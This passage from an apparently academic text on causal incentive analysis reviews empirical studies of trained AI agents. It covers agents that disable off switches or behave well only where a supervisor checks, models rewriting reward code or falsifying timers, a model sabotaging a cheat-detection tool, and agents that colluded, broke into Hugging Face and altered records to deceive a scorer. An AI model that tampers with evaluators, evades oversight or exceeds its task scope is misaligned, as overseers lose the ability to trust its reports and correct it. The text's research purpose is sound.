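To test for an arrow into a network's mechanism, an experimenter changes something else, retrains the network until it settles, and compares the results. In the same discussion, the co-author estimated that the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. Ten variables have 90 ordered pairs of mechanisms, and each pair may need several training runs. Some changes are impossible. For example, no experimenter can make a person's preferences respond to the world in an arbitrary way.

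The co-author accepted that nobody can yet run the procedure to list all the agents in an environment, and thought it was mainly useful for making arguments precise. Designers who know how a system works can often skip the experiment. In the interpretability example, they can tell without retraining the network that the rule mapping its internals to its behaviour is fixed. Where the structure is less clear, they could test a small version, though a larger network might adapt in ways the small one does not.

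Some systems adapt without retraining. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, distinguish adaptation by its speed: a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species evolves thicker fur over many generations. They note that language models can learn some things from a prompt. A designer can change the prompt's description of the interpreter and check whether the model's activations change to suit it, which takes far less compute than retraining. Such a change would suggest that the trained network itself adapts to its interpreter, but its absence would not show whether the training process does.

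## Evidence from trained systems

An instrumental control incentive depends on what optimal policies would do, but a trained system follows the policy its learning algorithm found. That policy may be far from optimal, or optimal for a different problem from the one in the designer's diagram. Whether the diagram's incentives predict what a trained system does is therefore partly an empirical question.

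### Learning algorithms that ignore interference

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose chosen action does not always take effect. A supervisor may override it, a safety filter may block it, or a damaged motor may carry out a different one. They extend the Markov decision process with a function

P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without interference it equals π(a | s). Because the function takes the whole policy as an input, it can also represent a supervisor who reads the activations of the agent's network before letting it proceed.

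Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives for an agent to avoid interference. An adversarial state incentive is a reason to do so by changing the world, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. An adversarial policy incentive is a reason to do so through the policy itself, for example if the agent's network comes to look harmless to whoever inspects it. A causal influence diagram of the actual problem allows for both.

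A trained agent's learning algorithm determines which of these it acts on. As in the work-or-guard example, Q-learning and Sarsa differ in which next action they use to estimate the value of the current action. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions of Sarsa and compare both with Q-learning and evolution strategies.

| Algorithm | Next action used in the estimate | Avoids interference by changing the world | Avoids interference through its policy |
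|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the one with the highest estimated value | no | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | one drawn from the agent's own policy | no | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | the one that actually took effect | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | none, since the algorithm compares the total reward of whole policies | yes | yes |

The equation that Q-learning solves does not include the function P_A, so its solution is the best policy for a world without interference, even though the agent trained with interference. The same holds for Virtual Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt prove that both algorithms reach this solution if training keeps visiting every combination of state and action. Empirical Sarsa also converges under suitable conditions, but only if its equations have a solution, and in some environments they have none.

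The algorithms were tested in an environment with three states. The agent chooses to do a task either in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time the environment sends it to the other one. In either place, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task, for a reward of −3.

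Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the numbers above, without discounting.

| | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits the flaw | tries to exploit it, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits the flaw | tries to exploit it, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
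| Evolution strategies | reality | completes the task | exploits the flaw | 2.7 |
| An honest policy, for comparison | reality | completes the task | completes the task | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt say the agents with the lowest reward are arguably the best of the four, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

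In one of two other gridworlds, the agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky that made its later moves erratic. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. The learning algorithm therefore determined whether the agent stayed open to correction or protected itself from accidents.

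These results support incentive analysis, provided that the diagram represents the problem the algorithm solves rather than the actual environment. Kenton and colleagues later redrew the diagram so that the agent's policy appears only as a mechanism node. Their version shows that the agent does not observe the supervisor's intervention before acting, although training can still adapt the policy to the intervention.

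The proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, which a large neural network cannot do. Ignoring interference with actions also does not stop an agent from interfering with its reward, as the standard agents in REALab did.

### Whether trained agents aim at reward

An algorithm can maximise reward without producing a system that wants reward. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that this is usual, for the same reason as Demski's critic: reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot may later work out what the button does, but if thoughts about the button played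 no part in earning past rewards, training has given it no desire to press the button.

One objection is that some algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the proofs require the agent to try everything, as Langlois and Everitt's condition does. A real-world agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Another objection is that training selects for high reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent gets reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects.

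Turner adds that a capable robot that cares about tidiness would leave the button alone because it would foresee how the reward would change it, the same reason given in *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*. A footnote credits Quintin Pope with the qualification that the robot might still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. In the terms of the earlier table on self-models, the robot has no reason to inflate its score but may have a reason to preserve its present evaluator.

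In 2023, Turner limited his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which use no model of the environment. In the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, one respondent argued that the essay's claim fails even for these methods, because they can train a network that itself learns to pursue reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward more often. A network without memory that has learned to pull the left lever will keep pulling it after the better lever changes sides. But a network that receives its past rewards as input, and has trained through many such changes, can switch levers after a few failures even with its weights frozen.

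Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the chance of a recent change is 1%. Each failure multiplies the odds of a change by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Four failures in a row raise the odds from 1:99 to 256:99, which makes switching the better choice.

This example shows that the training method does not determine what the trained network pursues. It does not show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because getting the reward is the whole task, so preferring the reward and preferring to complete the task would lead to the same behavior. Another respondent pointed out that some systems search for reward by design, such as a program that generates several answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest.

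*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the process that shapes an agent's dispositions from the process by which the agent chooses actions. After training ends, only the second continues, but in an agent that keeps learning, as people do, both happen at once. The essay *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrower version of Turner's claims but notes that researchers also select from outside the algorithm, by looking for systems that get high reward. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring network may therefore keep one that tampers with its evaluator, whatever that network's goal is.

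Turner has since come to think that training is more likely to produce reward optimizers than he first believed. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

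Much of the analysis of concepts assumes a planner that consults internal representations before it acts. Agents trained to play the game Sokoban have provided detailed evidence that ordinary training can produce such a planner. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network whose designers gave it no world model. Its activations form a grid that matches the game board, and it performs three rounds of computation before each move. The researchers looked for two concepts on each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it.

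The experiment used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. A probe given only the activations for a single square predicted both concepts far better than a probe given the board itself. Without this comparison, a probe might have been working out the player's route by itself instead of detecting it in the network.

Across the whole board, the decoded concepts form routes that connect boxes to targets. The network extends these routes from both ends and changes them when they turn out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans predicted its later behaviour more accurately, as we would expect if it were using the time to plan.

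Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses these plans by changing them. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' vectors to the activations to make the network represent the long route as its plan. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added vectors from untrained, random probes.

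| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes' results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the evidence is strongest for the player's route, and for the box's route in the third layer.

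In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network with the same architecture and found much of its plan without probes. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. In many channels, which the researchers call path channels, a high number means that a box or the player will move from that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference is not only due to the number of channels.

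They also traced how the network builds a plan. Some of its weights extend a route one square at a time, and so encode how a move changes position. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. Most of the analysis concerns one network, but four separately trained networks had similar path channels.

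These studies show that "model-free" training does not rule out a planner. They also provide evidence that internal representations affect later choices, which is one step in how a considering planner could gain from changing its concepts. The Sokoban network has part of a self-model, since it represents its own later moves.

But the Sokoban network's concepts describe routes, not how good an outcome is. Neither study identifies a representation of the evaluator, and the player in Sokoban cannot alter the reward or the network. No one has tested whether a network like this would protect or inflate such a representation.

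### Trying to change an agent's goal

If a network represented its goal as clearly as the Sokoban network represents its routes, an experimenter might redirect the network by editing that representation. One researcher tried this with an agent that plays Craftax, a game about gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps.

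Probes could predict from the agent's activations which goal it would pursue next. But probes given only the game's state did about equally well, because what the player has and sees usually makes the next goal obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

Editing the weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for hunting cows, then copied some of each retrained network's weights into the original. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new task. The researcher concluded that the agent probably had separate reflexes for different tasks rather than one planner that could take any goal.

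The probes' failure to find a goal in the activations could mean that the network has no explicit goal, or that it has one the probes missed. In the maze-solving agent that Mini and colleagues studied in 2023, editing a representation connected with the goal changed where the agent went. If an agent has only reflexes, a diagram with a single utility node can still summarise what training rewarded, but it may be a poor guide to how the agent will respond to a new way to raise its score.

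### Gaming and tampering by language models

Language models can sometimes edit the code that scores them, so they offer a more direct test. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Anthropic's model Claude on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, starting with flattery. In the final task, the models had access to the code that computed their reward. The models rewrote this code in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials, while a model that hadn't been trained in gaming never did so in 100,000 trials.

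Turner takes the low count as support for his view, since the models almost never tampered with the reward function even when they plainly could. But the comparison with the untrained model suggests that learning to game a reward can occasionally lead a model to tamper with it. In this task, the path from the model's action through the reward function to the reward was short and open, yet the models rarely used it, so the existence of such a path is weak evidence of how often models will tamper.

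Later systems were more capable and cheated far more often. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a larger, more varied set. When asked to make a program faster, for instance, o3 interfered with the timer so that the program appeared to finish almost at once.

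Whether that is tampering depends on where one draws the evaluator's boundary. The timer can count as part of the reward function or as an instrument that the reward function reads. It seems more natural to treat it as an instrument, like a camera, which makes this a case of observation tampering. By contrast, writing a program that merely contains the expected answers to a known set of tests is gaming, because the tests still run and report their results correctly.

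Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks the company had used in real training. The researchers had first given it documents describing possible cheats. Some of the cheats went beyond gaming the tests by making them report success without a correct program. Once the model cheated regularly, it also misbehaved in ways that training had never rewarded. When asked to work on a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of runs.

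A diagram of the programming task would show the incentive to cheat but would not predict the sabotage, because sabotage earned no reward in that task. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the spread to other behaviour, even though the model kept cheating. The path from action to reward was the same under both instructions, so the difference must come from what the network learned about itself or its situation, which the diagram leaves out.

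### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated together, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, shared a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

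Within a few hours, the agents found a general way to get the test's answers without solving its tasks. But they had concluded from a paper about the test that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by obvious cheating, so they worked together to make the cheating look legitimate. Some swapped the programs they were supposed to break into for easier ones, some tried to manipulate the scorer, and some tried to alter the records of their own actions.

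The attack grew out of this work. According to Greenblatt, the agents' most common stated reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The full report, as quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, describes the attack as "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". METR (2026) also found that agents took part despite recognising that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

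The agents were mistaken about the scorer, so a diagram of what they believed explains their behaviour better than the designer's diagram does. Disguising a cheat would have gained nothing in the designer's diagram, but the agents' diagram had a path from their actions through the records to the scorer and then to the score.

The attack fits the concept of value of information. Suppose an agent cannot solve its task honestly but knows two ways to disguise a cheat. There are two equally likely scorers, and each disguise would satisfy a different one. If the agent picks a disguise at random, it has a ½ chance of passing. If it first learns which scorer is in use, it is certain to pass, so the information is worth half the value of a pass. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which left agents with little to lose by cheating.

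| Behaviour | Kind of interference |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the reward code, in the experiment by Denison and colleagues | reward function tampering |
| Falsifying a timer, in METR's 2025 tests | observation tampering |
| Making tests report false success, in Anthropic's training | observation tampering, or reward function tampering if the model changed the testing code |
| Getting ExploitGym's answers without solving the tasks | gaming |
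| Substituting easier programs or altering records in ExploitGym | attempted observation tampering |
| Trying to manipulate ExploitGym's scorer | attempted reward function tampering |
| Breaking into Hugging Face to learn about the scorer | preparation for tampering |

The agents' motives are harder to establish than their actions, because the investigators inferred motives from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused their choices. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not question. They also relied partly on other AI models to read roughly 1,300 transcripts, and their agreement with OpenAI limited them to a few questions about one week.

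More than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs an agent had deliberately falsified. The examples the investigators saw were easy to notice, and agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Hundreds of others taking the same kind of test did not join either, so a shared incentive cannot be the whole explanation.

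It also remains unclear whether the agents wanted a high score for its own sake or had learned to pass whatever test they were given. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and to investigate which motives produced the most serious ones and how training and deployment created those motives. Incentive analysis can narrow that search by listing what an agent stood to gain, but several motives can lead to the same behavior.

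### Whether language models can steer their own concepts

A planner that inflates its own concept needs some access to its internal states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested language models for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activation pattern that a concept produces in a model, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

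The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It almost never reported an injection when there was none. In the successful trials, it reported the injection before the concept had influenced any text it could have read back, so it must have relied on something internal.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word. The models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Both instructions contained the word, so just reading it cannot explain the difference. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect.

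This matters for evaluators made from an agent's concepts. If designers scored a model by the activation of its diamond concept, the model might raise the score by thinking about diamonds, without changing the concept's parameters or putting any diamonds in the goal area. Comparing the parameters with a saved copy would not reveal what the model had done. In the diagram for a planner with a goal about activation, this possibility adds a direct arrow from the move A₁ to the activation Z₂.

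The experiments do not show that a model would do this unprompted, or that it can change how a concept responds to future inputs. The promised reward may have had an effect because the model can follow implied instructions, rather than because it pursues reward. Models failed to detect the injected pattern in about four out of five trials, and injecting a pattern puts a network into a state it would not normally enter. A model might pass the test with a narrow mechanism that registers unusual activations, without any general model of itself. To test for an incentive, researchers could make a model's score depend on one of its activations without telling it, let it learn from the scores, and check whether the activation rises while its performance on the task stays the same.
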